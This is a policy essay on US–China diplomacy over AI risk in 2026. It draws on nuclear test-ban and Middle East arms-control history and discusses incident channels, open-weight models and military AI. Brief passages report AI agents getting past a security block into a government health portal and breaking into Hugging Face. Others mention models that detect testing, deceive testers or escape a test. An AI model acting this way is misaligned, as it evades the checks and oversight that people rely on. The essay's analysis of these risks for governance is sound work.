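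Officials can also write rules about behavior instead of places. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reports that in 2014 the two countries agreed on rules for military ships and aircraft that meet at sea or in the air, and added an annex on air encounters the next year. A pilot can keep a safe distance from another plane without knowing whose airspace his government thinks he is in. Either country can still protest under these rules. After a maritime safety meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, China objected to threats to its sovereignty "under the pretext of freedom of navigation and overflight". Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) described this as an apparent reference to operations in the Taiwan Strait and nearby waters.

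Similar wording might help with the drone and the coast guard ship. If the governments agreed to report AI accidents that harm "the other country", Beijing could leave out the sinking. If they agreed to report any accident "that could bring their forces into conflict", Beijing would have to report it, but could do so without conceding anything about Taiwan's status. For chips, a text could refer to manufacturers rather than governments. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose summit Xi hosted in Shenzhen, has long used similar wording, calling its members "economies" and Taiwan "Chinese Taipei".

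The choice of participants can matter as much as the wording. In August 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads the US Indo-Pacific Command, met in Canada with General Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan. In its account of the meeting, the US mentioned only better communication and safe, professional conduct, but both men presumably knew they were most likely to need these around Taiwan.

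### The defense working group

A US–China working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. China's defense ministry counted this as the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The group first met by video in October 2020 to discuss general principles for preventing and managing crises, according to a Pentagon release on Defense-Aerospace. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls the November meeting the group's first, but it was only the first since the September summit.

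Neither government has published a detailed agenda for the November meeting. China said the officials discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed, communicate better and avoid miscalculation. The Pentagon said they discussed practical ways to reduce risk, additional channels for managing a crisis, and how to exchange information quickly. The reported statements mention neither Taiwan nor AI, although the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia led the American delegation.

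The group's name covers two different aims. According to China-US Focus, Washington prioritizes managing crises, while Beijing prioritizes preventing them. For example, an American officer wants to know whom to call after a collision, but his Chinese counterpart may answer that there would be no collision if American ships and aircraft stayed farther away.

The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication. China announced it after the September summit, but the White House left it out of its list of results. World Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, noted that China had not explained whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for existing lines or define which events should lead to a call.

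By 16 November the negotiations were moving slowly, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of another report in the same Hong Kong newspaper. Beijing had proposed the memorandum, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Experts thought the existing arrangements were adequate for accidental collisions but not for a major crisis over Taiwan.

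The presidents agreed at the same summit to create the separate incident channel for AI. They have not made clear which line an officer should use if a weapon's software causes an accident near Taiwan.

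## Two earlier negotiations that left a subject out

A dispute over Taiwan halts talks from outside. A subject that organizers leave out can also come up again during the negotiation itself, but this may take years. The talks on AI are too recent to show it, but two older negotiations have ended. In Geneva in 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists worked out how to detect nuclear tests without discussing whether to stop them. Between 1992 and 1995, Israel and thirteen Arab states discussed arms control while putting off the question of Israel's nuclear weapons. Both negotiations were official and produced plans that governments mostly did not carry out.

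### The Conference of Experts

In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests created public pressure for a ban. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing before setting up monitoring, while the United States wanted monitoring first because it feared secret tests in a closed society. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that scientists begin by studying how to detect tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed to the study in May.

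The two governments understood their agreement differently. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets took this to mean that a ban would follow, while the Americans thought the scientists would find out whether a ban was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, but the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

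The conference opened on 1 July. According to Scoville's CIA account of the meeting, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the Soviets spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates refused. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, then gave way. From then until 21 August, the scientists kept almost entirely to technical matters.

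Most nuclear tests are hard to hide. An explosion in the air produces sound waves, a radio pulse and radioactive debris. Instruments can detect even a small explosion in the ocean from 10,000 kilometers away. A deep underground explosion may be detectable only by its seismic waves, which look much like those of a small earthquake. The scientists had data from just one such test, the American Rainier explosion in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy released by 1,700 tons of TNT.

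The scientists relied on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should rise first at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should drop first at some of them. Background noise can hide a faint first movement, so they wanted clear readings from at least five stations. The Western team refused to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion, because a technician could make a rise look like a drop by switching a few wires.

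The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to detect. The Western team calculated that detecting one-kiloton explosions would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested five kilotons as a compromise. The conference recommended 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which were supposed to identify 90 percent of seismic events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

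The Soviets made large concessions to get this far. They accepted 15 to 20 posts on their territory, each with 30 or more staff, and occasional flights by their own aircraft with foreign observers on board. They also accepted inspections in principle. Before the conference, many American delegates suspected that Moscow wanted a ban it could cheat on. Scoville changed his mind partly because the Soviets kept asking for a network that could detect smaller explosions. He predicted that they would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating, and they openly abandoned one in 1961.

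### Two readings of the same explosions

Diplomats began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests on 31 October 1958 and spent three weeks unable to agree on an agenda. The scientists had not settled who could order an inspection or who would staff the monitoring posts. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. In February 1959 the Soviets rejected international crews even for posts in countries without nuclear weapons, such as India and Sweden, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*.

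By then new data had also cast doubt on the technical agreement. In October 1958 the United States had set off several more underground explosions in Nevada, as part of a series called Hardtack II. American seismologists concluded that explosions produced weaker signals than the conference had assumed, so a test of a given size could be mistaken for a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are more common. They now thought the network would be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

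Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then showed how a country might muffle a test. If it set off the bomb in a large enough cavity, the blast would not permanently deform the surrounding rock, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion would then look like a one-kiloton one. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. The Soviets were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

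Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 and first argued about their task. The Americans had instructions to revise the estimates, but Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet team, treated the 1958 report as binding. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* uses the transcripts to show that the scientists then divided by nationality on almost everything. The Soviets rejected the new data because the American seismographs did not exactly match the 1958 specifications. They also wanted to leave out readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from an explosion, where the structure of the earth weakens the waves, while the Americans insisted on using every reading.

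These choices led to different formulas for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For one kiloton, log *Y* is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. By the American estimate, 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, and by the Soviet estimate only 3,000. The two estimates get closer as explosions get larger, and they match at about 45 kilotons. The two sides therefore disagreed most about small tests, which were the easiest to hide.

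Barth found no instruction to the American scientists to emphasize disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, defended the muffling theory even though it weakened the case for one. He did so alongside Latter, who opposed a ban.

The data were uncertain enough for honest people to read them differently, and each team had its own standard of certainty. The Americans wanted an "adequate" system, but seismic measurements could not determine what was adequate. That depended on how much risk of cheating they would accept in return for a ban, and so on how much they wanted one. The scientists had agreed in 1958 not to discuss this question, but in 1959 they argued about it indirectly, by disputing magnitudes and instruments.

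### What the technical agenda achieved

The conference started the negotiations and gave the diplomats a detailed proposal to argue over. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The scientists had found the air and the oceans relatively easy to monitor, though fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis also pushed governments towards the treaty. The treaty left out underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

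Technical work could not settle the number of inspections. In the winter before the treaty, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev offered two or three. Better seismology could reduce the number of suspicious events, but it could not determine how many foreign inspectors a secretive government should tolerate.

The American estimates also turned out to be far too pessimistic. Romney had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was clear the true number was about zero. The network proposed in 1958, which nobody built, would have worked much better than its designers expected. Scientists learned this partly because the dispute persuaded Washington to pay for research. According to Barth,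 the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s.

Bad data was only one reason underground testing stayed legal. By the late 1960s monitoring was as good as Washington had asked for in 1963, yet governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996. American military leaders had made continued underground testing a condition of supporting the 1963 treaty. While the data were uncertain, opponents of a ban could say they were worried about cheating, and some were, but they had other reasons to oppose it once that worry weakened.

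### Arms control in the Middle East

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored a peace conference in Madrid. It led to direct negotiations between Israel and its neighbors and to five working groups on regional problems, including one on Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS). Israel, thirteen Arab states and a Palestinian delegation took part in ACRS. Syria and Lebanon stayed away, and the organizers did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya.

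The participants kept no official records, partly because Israel expected the other delegations to campaign against it. To help make up for this, Notte and Kane (2022) interviewed 40 former delegates for *An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) Working Group*. The interviews took place about 30 years after the events. Russians and delegates from the Gulf and North Africa were especially hard to reach, but the main antagonists, Egypt and Israel, are both represented.

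Israel wanted to begin with confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, which reduce the risk that a misunderstanding will start a war. It would discuss limits on weapons once its neighbors had made peace and shown that they would keep it. Israeli delegates feared that any discussion of nuclear disarmament would put them on "a slippery slope", and one compared starting with disarmament to building a house from the roof.

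Egypt had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1981, giving up the right to nuclear weapons, and wanted Israel to accept the same obligation. An Egyptian delegate told Notte and Kane that the region could not have a security framework while Israel had nuclear capabilities. Egypt had already made peace with Israel, so it had less to gain from the direct negotiations than other Arab states did. Among the working groups, it was mainly interested in ACRS.

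The American organizers preferred Israel's order but kept nuclear weapons on the agenda. In November 1993 they divided the work into two "baskets". Diplomats discussed principles, long-term goals and verification in the conceptual basket, while military and technical experts worked on practical measures in the operational one. Egypt worried that the practical work would move faster than the conceptual work. To reassure it, the delegates adopted the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", and put finished measures aside until there was a complete settlement.

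The practical work did run ahead. Jentleson (1996), in *The Middle East Arms Control and Regional Security Talks*, recalls that naval officers from ten delegations met in Canada in August 1994 and found few professional differences. Jentleson had served on the American delegation. By the end of the sixth plenary meeting, in Tunis that December, the participants had agreed on:

- a communications network, to start in March 1995 and later move to a permanent site in Cairo
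- a regional security center in Jordan, with branches in Qatar and Tunisia
- exchanges of senior officers' résumés and unclassified military publications, and some terms for announcing exercises in advance
- a naval demonstration off Tunisia of search and rescue and of ways to prevent incidents at sea

Over the same period, the diplomats' main text was downgraded. In February 1994 they drafted a declaration of principles that included the goal of a region free of weapons of mass destruction. Saudi Arabia insisted on calling it just a "declaration". In October Israel and Egypt argued over whether to mention the NPT, and the text became a "statement". The delegates in Tunis paid it little attention.

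### How Egypt's patience ran out

Egypt had let the practical work go ahead in the hope that Israel would then begin serious talks about nuclear weapons. By the time of the Tunis meeting, Egypt's delegates had decided that Israel never would. They also faced a deadline, because members of the NPT were to decide in the spring of 1995 whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. The Washington Institute's *Extending the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (1995) reported that Egypt was threatening to oppose the indefinite extension unless Israel joined the treaty, which Israel refused to do.

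American diplomats, led by Vice President Al Gore, persuaded Egypt to back down over the treaty, but not over ACRS. Egypt blocked the next plenary, planned for Amman. According to UNIDIR's *Parties of the Madrid Peace Conference*, the talks were on hold by mid-1995 because of both wider trouble in the peace process and the dispute over when to discuss nuclear weapons. A few technical meetings continued until September. In April 1996, Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Musa, said there was "no room for any discussion about regional security cooperation" while the nuclear issue remained unsolved.

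The rule that had reassured Egypt also made the practical measures easier to delay, because a dispute over nuclear weapons could now hold up an agreement on rescuing sailors. But without the rule, Egypt might never have let the practical work begin. Putting nuclear weapons first would probably have kept Israel away, since it had joined reluctantly and under American pressure. It is hard to think of an order of topics that both countries would have accepted for long.

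Jentleson thinks Egypt acted more from political rivalry than from fear of an Israeli attack. Jordan made peace with Israel in October 1994 and accepted a treaty that put off a ban on weapons of mass destruction until the region was fully at peace. Egypt was losing its leadership of the Arab delegations, and pressing the nuclear issue was a way to reassert it. Saudi opposition and Syria's absence also caused trouble. Jentleson, a former American delegate, might be inclined to find Egypt unreasonable, and the Egyptians whom Notte and Kane interviewed described equal obligations as a longstanding aim. If Egypt did use the issue to regain influence, it could do so only because the group had left a real grievance unaddressed.

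The practical measures went largely unused. Israel and Arab states did not meet face to face on regional arms control again until 2013, when they held informal consultations in Switzerland that also involved Iran. The consultations failed after five rounds.

### Two ways an excluded subject returns

The Geneva talks excluded the question of whether nuclear testing should stop, but in 1959 the scientists' views on it still affected which of the disputed readings they were willing to count. In the Middle East talks, Egypt brought back the postponed question of when Israel would discuss its arsenal, which had always been Egypt's main concern. Better seismographs or naval exercises could not have answered that question.

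The two negotiations also had different warning signs. American physicists who disagreed sharply at home about a test ban took the same side on every technical point when they faced the Soviets. An organizer who sees this should suspect that the experts are no longer arguing only about the evidence. In ACRS the warning was the growing gap between the two baskets. Israel saw each new practical agreement as progress, while Egypt saw it as further proof that the nuclear talks would never come.

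Like the Egyptians, the Soviets in 1958 had accepted a technical agenda as a step towards a ban. When Fedorov refused to reopen the report, he was also defending what his government thought it had been promised.

Talks about verifying limits on AI could end up like the 1959 meeting, with each side's experts defending the measurements that suit their government. China's complaint about chip export controls is more like Egypt's, because Chinese officials may cooperate on safety while expecting the controls to come up later. But Israel's arsenal was plainly a subject for an arms control group, while export controls are a separate dispute from AI safety, so organizers have a better reason to leave them to other talks.

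### Where the comparison with AI fails

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and a rival can record them from its own territory. The scientists of 1959 disagreed about how strong the waves were, but they knew to look for them. AI has no agreed physical signal of this kind. A data center's power use may suggest its size, but not which model it is training or whether that model is dangerous. Someone can copy a finished model to another computer without producing a signal that a distant instrument would detect.

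Experts also disagree about what they would be trying to detect. A nuclear explosion either happened or did not, but the Beijing red lines have no agreed thresholds, so AI experts have even more room than the seismologists had to interpret the evidence along national lines. Time may also help them less. A five-kiloton explosion in the same rock shook the ground as much in 1970 as in 1958, so seismologists could use each year's data to improve their estimates. AI models change with every release, and some can detect when they are being tested.

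Another difference is that private companies build the leading AI models, and their engineers hold much of the evidence that negotiators would need. Governments owned the bombs and controlled the test sites, so they could stop nuclear testing by giving an order. During the moratorium that began in 1958, American weapons laboratories were not even allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation for a test. A government that promised to pause some kind of AI training would have to make its companies comply, and might need a new law to do so. Companies also compete, so arguments over AI data could divide them as well as countries. For example, an American developer may favor a test that its own model passes and another American model fails.

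The Middle East group also had a sponsor with power over its members. The United States got Israel to attend and talked Egypt out of a fight over the NPT, although it could not save the working group. No outside government has that much influence over both Washington and Beijing.

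## Non-state misuse and the government talks of 2026

The official AI talks between Washington and Beijing lapsed after Geneva, and no outside sponsor could bring the two governments back, so they needed a reason of their own. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave them one. The Los Angeles Times reported that people in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and hospitals.

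### From Mythos to a dialogue

The two governments changed course quickly. In May, the week Trump visited Beijing, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, still saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two sides had already quietly discussed an emergency channel because Mythos had alarmed them both. A senior American official said they had yet to decide how formal it would be.

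Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an official dialogue but said little publicly about its subjects. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* described technology issues as only lightly discussed there. The documents each side published over the summer are a better guide to those subjects, and both sides raised misuse. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which covered malicious use of advanced models. In July the chair of the World AI Conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites both as signs that the governments were taking AI safety more seriously.

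On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

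This put AI under the same negotiators that many Americans wanted to leave chips to. In 2024, diplomats and White House staff had led the talks.

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that, by China's account, Xi said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. In a fact sheet published late on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", a channel for warning each other of incidents, and another meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

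The two governments still disagreed about who should write international rules. Three days after the fact sheet, China's foreign ministry said it would gladly keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

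### Why misuse was easier to discuss

Non-state misuse could harm both countries. A criminal gang could use a model to lock hospital computers for ransom in Ohio or in Sichuan, and neither government has to persuade the other that this would be bad. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had been able to dismiss runaway AI as academic, but it was harder to dismiss software flaws that a model had actually found.

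The two governments can also discuss non-state misuse without accusing each other, since the culprits are terrorists and fraudsters. Experts can discuss much of the topic in technical terms, including whether a model helps a beginner break into a network, how a company should check its customers' identities, and which orders for synthetic DNA a laboratory should refuse.

These advantages can disappear quickly. Some hackers work for a government part of the time, and test questions about weapons are too dangerous to share. The topic can also easily turn into an accusation. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A Chinese official could reasonably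 hear this as a complaint about China rather than about criminals.

The talks probably resumed for reasons beyond the choice of topic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that overtook the best American ones could put the talks at risk, even if both governments feared terrorists as much as before.

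### The Tsinghua proposal

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University published her proposal on 3 September, between the Beijing and Washington summits. She sorts the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as job losses. She would begin with non-state misuse because it offers "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation", and would address cyberattacks and biological weapons first.

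To address cyberattacks, Xiao suggests that the governments agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable uses of AI in hacking. She also suggests that they work together against deepfakes and fraud, and make their watermarking technologies compatible so that software in one country can recognize AI-generated images from the other.

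Xiao takes her three categories from the International AI Safety Report, but she has narrowed the report's first category. In her earlier reply to Sisson she called it "malicious use", which includes misuse by states. In the September article it covers only misuse by non-state actors. This makes the category easier for diplomats to accept, but it leaves out the best-equipped hackers, who work for governments.

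Some of her measures would make those hackers a topic of the talks again. A ransomware gang would ignore a voluntary list of unacceptable attacks, so if the list restrained anyone, it would be the two governments. Xiao may intend this, since officials who would refuse to discuss their own hacking might discuss a list meant for everybody. But American and Chinese cyber commands would notice that the list restrained them, and the topic would then be no easier to negotiate than the 2015 cyber agreement was.

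Xiao also thinks systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive category. Both countries worry about children's use of AI and about employment, and they could discuss schools without revealing secrets. An organizer who wanted only a friendly first meeting would start with these risks. Xiao presumably puts misuse first because it is more urgent and the two countries can do more about it together.

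For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare testing methods, ways of classifying risks and rules for releasing models. Bessent described something similar in November.

According to Xiao, the main obstacles are political rather than technical. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington issued its rule on renting advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders met anyway. Her condition was therefore not necessary for a meeting to happen, though it may still be necessary for a meeting to be useful. Her center does research for Chinese ministries, but she also criticized Beijing fairly bluntly for not having publicly set out a clear agenda, which left Washington to propose many of the topics.

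### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Several leading Chinese companies do this with their best models, while the leading American developers keep theirs private. Some American companies publish models too, but the two countries' strongest developers differ enough to make open-weight models the hardest test of Xiao's idea.

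The developer of a private model can monitor how customers use it, close suspicious accounts and quickly add filters. A developer who has published a model can do none of this to the copies other people have downloaded, and users can retrain those copies to answer questions the original refused. If the two governments agreed to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, Anthropic would have to change little because it already restricts Mythos, but a Chinese company might have to stop publishing its best models.

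The dispute had already begun when Xiao wrote. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, and people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close Chinese open-weight models had come to American ones. She writes that American officials considered additional security reviews of such models and that Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

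Part of the American complaint is that Chinese companies have copied American models through distillation. The Los Angeles Times reported that an April memo from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said people who copy models this way deliberately remove the safety protections. If this is true, a terrorist could download a capable model without those protections. This is a serious argument about misuse, but also one for protecting American companies from cheaper competition, and Chinese officials can't easily tell which concern motivates an American delegate.

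Chinese officials, in return, complain about American release policy. When Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, it denied Chinese experts a tool that could have helped them find security flaws in their own banks and hospitals. Open models can help defenders as well as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them, according to Xiao.

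So both governments would lose from an attack, but preventing one would burden them very differently. Experts could reduce the problem by discussing which test results should delay a release, whatever form the release takes, though the same rule could still cause unequal delays. Suppose both countries used the same test for help with pathogens, and an American and a Chinese model both failed it. The American company might add a filter and release its model a week later. The Chinese company would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data, as the IDAIS signatories recommended in London, and perhaps train the model again.

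An American delegation might need to offer something to make up for this. It could promise that American companies would warn China about the security holes their models find in widely used software, since Xiao lists vulnerability notification as a subject for better communication. But some of those holes are useful to American spies, who would have to give them up.

### What an incident channel must settle

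A working hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said it immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China declined. China's defense ministry said that the United States, by using force, had failed to create the right atmosphere for talks. The ministry treated the call as a favor conditional on good behavior, and nothing obliged it to answer.

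After an AI incident, the two governments may know much less than they did in 2023, when both knew that there was a balloon and whose it was. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

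Bessent has described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly. The government that has lost control of something gives the warning, and the other only has to listen. A government that found strange agents in its power grid would instead want to ask whether they came from the other country and whether anyone there could stop them. Austin's request was closer to this kind of question. The two governments could promise to acknowledge every such question within, say, an hour, even if the only reply was that they were investigating. Either side could easily check whether the other had kept this promise.

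Three experts gave VOA different views of what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. None of them offered a complete rule, and which events count would depend heavily on the wording.

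| Case | Triolo: entry without permission | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies files from a foreign health agency and damages nothing | Yes | No | Only if it happened during research |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Only if it happened during research |
| An unreleased model deceives its testers but stays in the laboratory | No | No | Yes |
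| Criminals use a downloaded model to disable a payment system | Only if an AI agent broke in | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot's mistake nearly leads a navy to board a merchant ship | No | No | No |

The last case is based on a September CNN report, which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV retold. An American intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. At the last moment, an officer checked the analyst's report and found that AI had helped write it. A similar mistake about a Chinese ship could start a crisis, but all three suggestions would leave it out because no system broke into anything and nobody was harmed.

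A low threshold for calling would bring many calls about minor break-ins, and officials might stop taking them seriously. A high one could leave the line unused for years, and its first use would then come during a disaster. The governments could avoid both problems by having staff exchange routine notices about small incidents and keeping urgent calls for large ones.

Private companies usually learn of an incident before governments do. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data got past a security block and into a government health data portal. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and told Australia by email on 10 September, according to CCTV. If the portal had been Chinese, even a perfect line of communication between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning for almost three months. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic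 rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to inform each other.

Companies and governments will also worry about what a warning reveals. An American official who told Beijing that an unreleased model had escaped from a test would confirm that the model exists and that it can escape. Guest and Williams warned about this kind of unintended disclosure, though in an emergency the warning may still be justified. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

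Bessent and He have negotiated the arrangement, but neither would know how to stop a runaway agent. Triolo suggests having technical staff answer emergency calls, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Sisson proposes telling the two leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Xiao proposes a more modest first step of setting up emergency contact points at the relevant agencies. This would at least give each side someone to call, and the governments would not have to finish an agreement first.

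The channel may not exist yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it was already operating. On 10 November, Bessent still said the two countries were setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent is the better source because he led the negotiations. Rudd may have heard of an informal line between the two teams.

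### Bessent's claim about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later in the interview said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

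These are different promises. An unmanned patrol boat that picks out a small vessel and fires on it by itself would break the rule about "any" decision but arguably not the one about major operations. The first rule would go much further than the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also seem to rule out autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them, unless switching the weapon on counts as human involvement. The second rule would change little, since generals and politicians already decide when to begin major operations.

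China's account of the meeting is broader and does not mention armed forces. Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it permanently under human control, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a Romanian summary. Rediff (2026) printed a similar line from Xinhua beside Bessent's claim, as though they described the same agreement. They may, because "human control" can include control of weapons, but a Chinese official could accept Xi's statement without accepting any limit on the Chinese military.

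No White House text settles the matter. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted on 20 November that the United States had not published its own account of the talks. In September, it had released a fact sheet the day after the state dinner. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the following week, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

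Trump was vaguer than his Treasury secretary. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

Bessent's account may well be accurate, since he was at the meeting and staff summaries often omit things that leaders say. But both governments supported the 2024 statement in writing, while this agreement is known only from one official's recollection. Anyone planning talks on military AI can cite his account as a sign that the presidents are willing to hear about the subject, but not as a commitment by China.

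### The November session

The dialogue was also supposed to take place in November. Sputnik reported that Bessent said in his speech on the 10th that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. Their teams were preparing the agenda and the list of participants, again within the trade consultation mechanism.

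It is unclear whether the session took place, because neither government appears to have published an account of one. Officials may have postponed it, held it quietly, or decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was enough. The September session also received little publicity, so the lack of an account is only weak evidence that this one was cancelled.

Bessent's plans show that the agenda was changing. Alarm about a hacking tool had brought the governments together, but in November he emphasized testing, human judgment and warnings about incidents. All three would help against criminals and terrorists, and also if a model went wrong with no criminal involved, the danger that the Chinese delegation had dismissed in Geneva. Non-state misuse may have let the officials discuss loss of control without embarrassing either side. Or the three subjects may be general enough for each government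 to read its own concerns into them.

### What is left for unofficial talks

By late 2026 the governments had taken up, at least in name, most of the topics scientists and scholars had been discussing without them. But six months after the Beijing summit, they had publicly agreed to little more than to keep talking and set up a channel. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Track II participants have been discussing these questions since at least 2019.

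Unofficial groups could do some of the preparation that officials have no time for. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have written such scenarios for years, and a similar group could rehearse the hospital case and record what each side needed to know in the first hour. Officials could then use the results to decide what a warning should contain.

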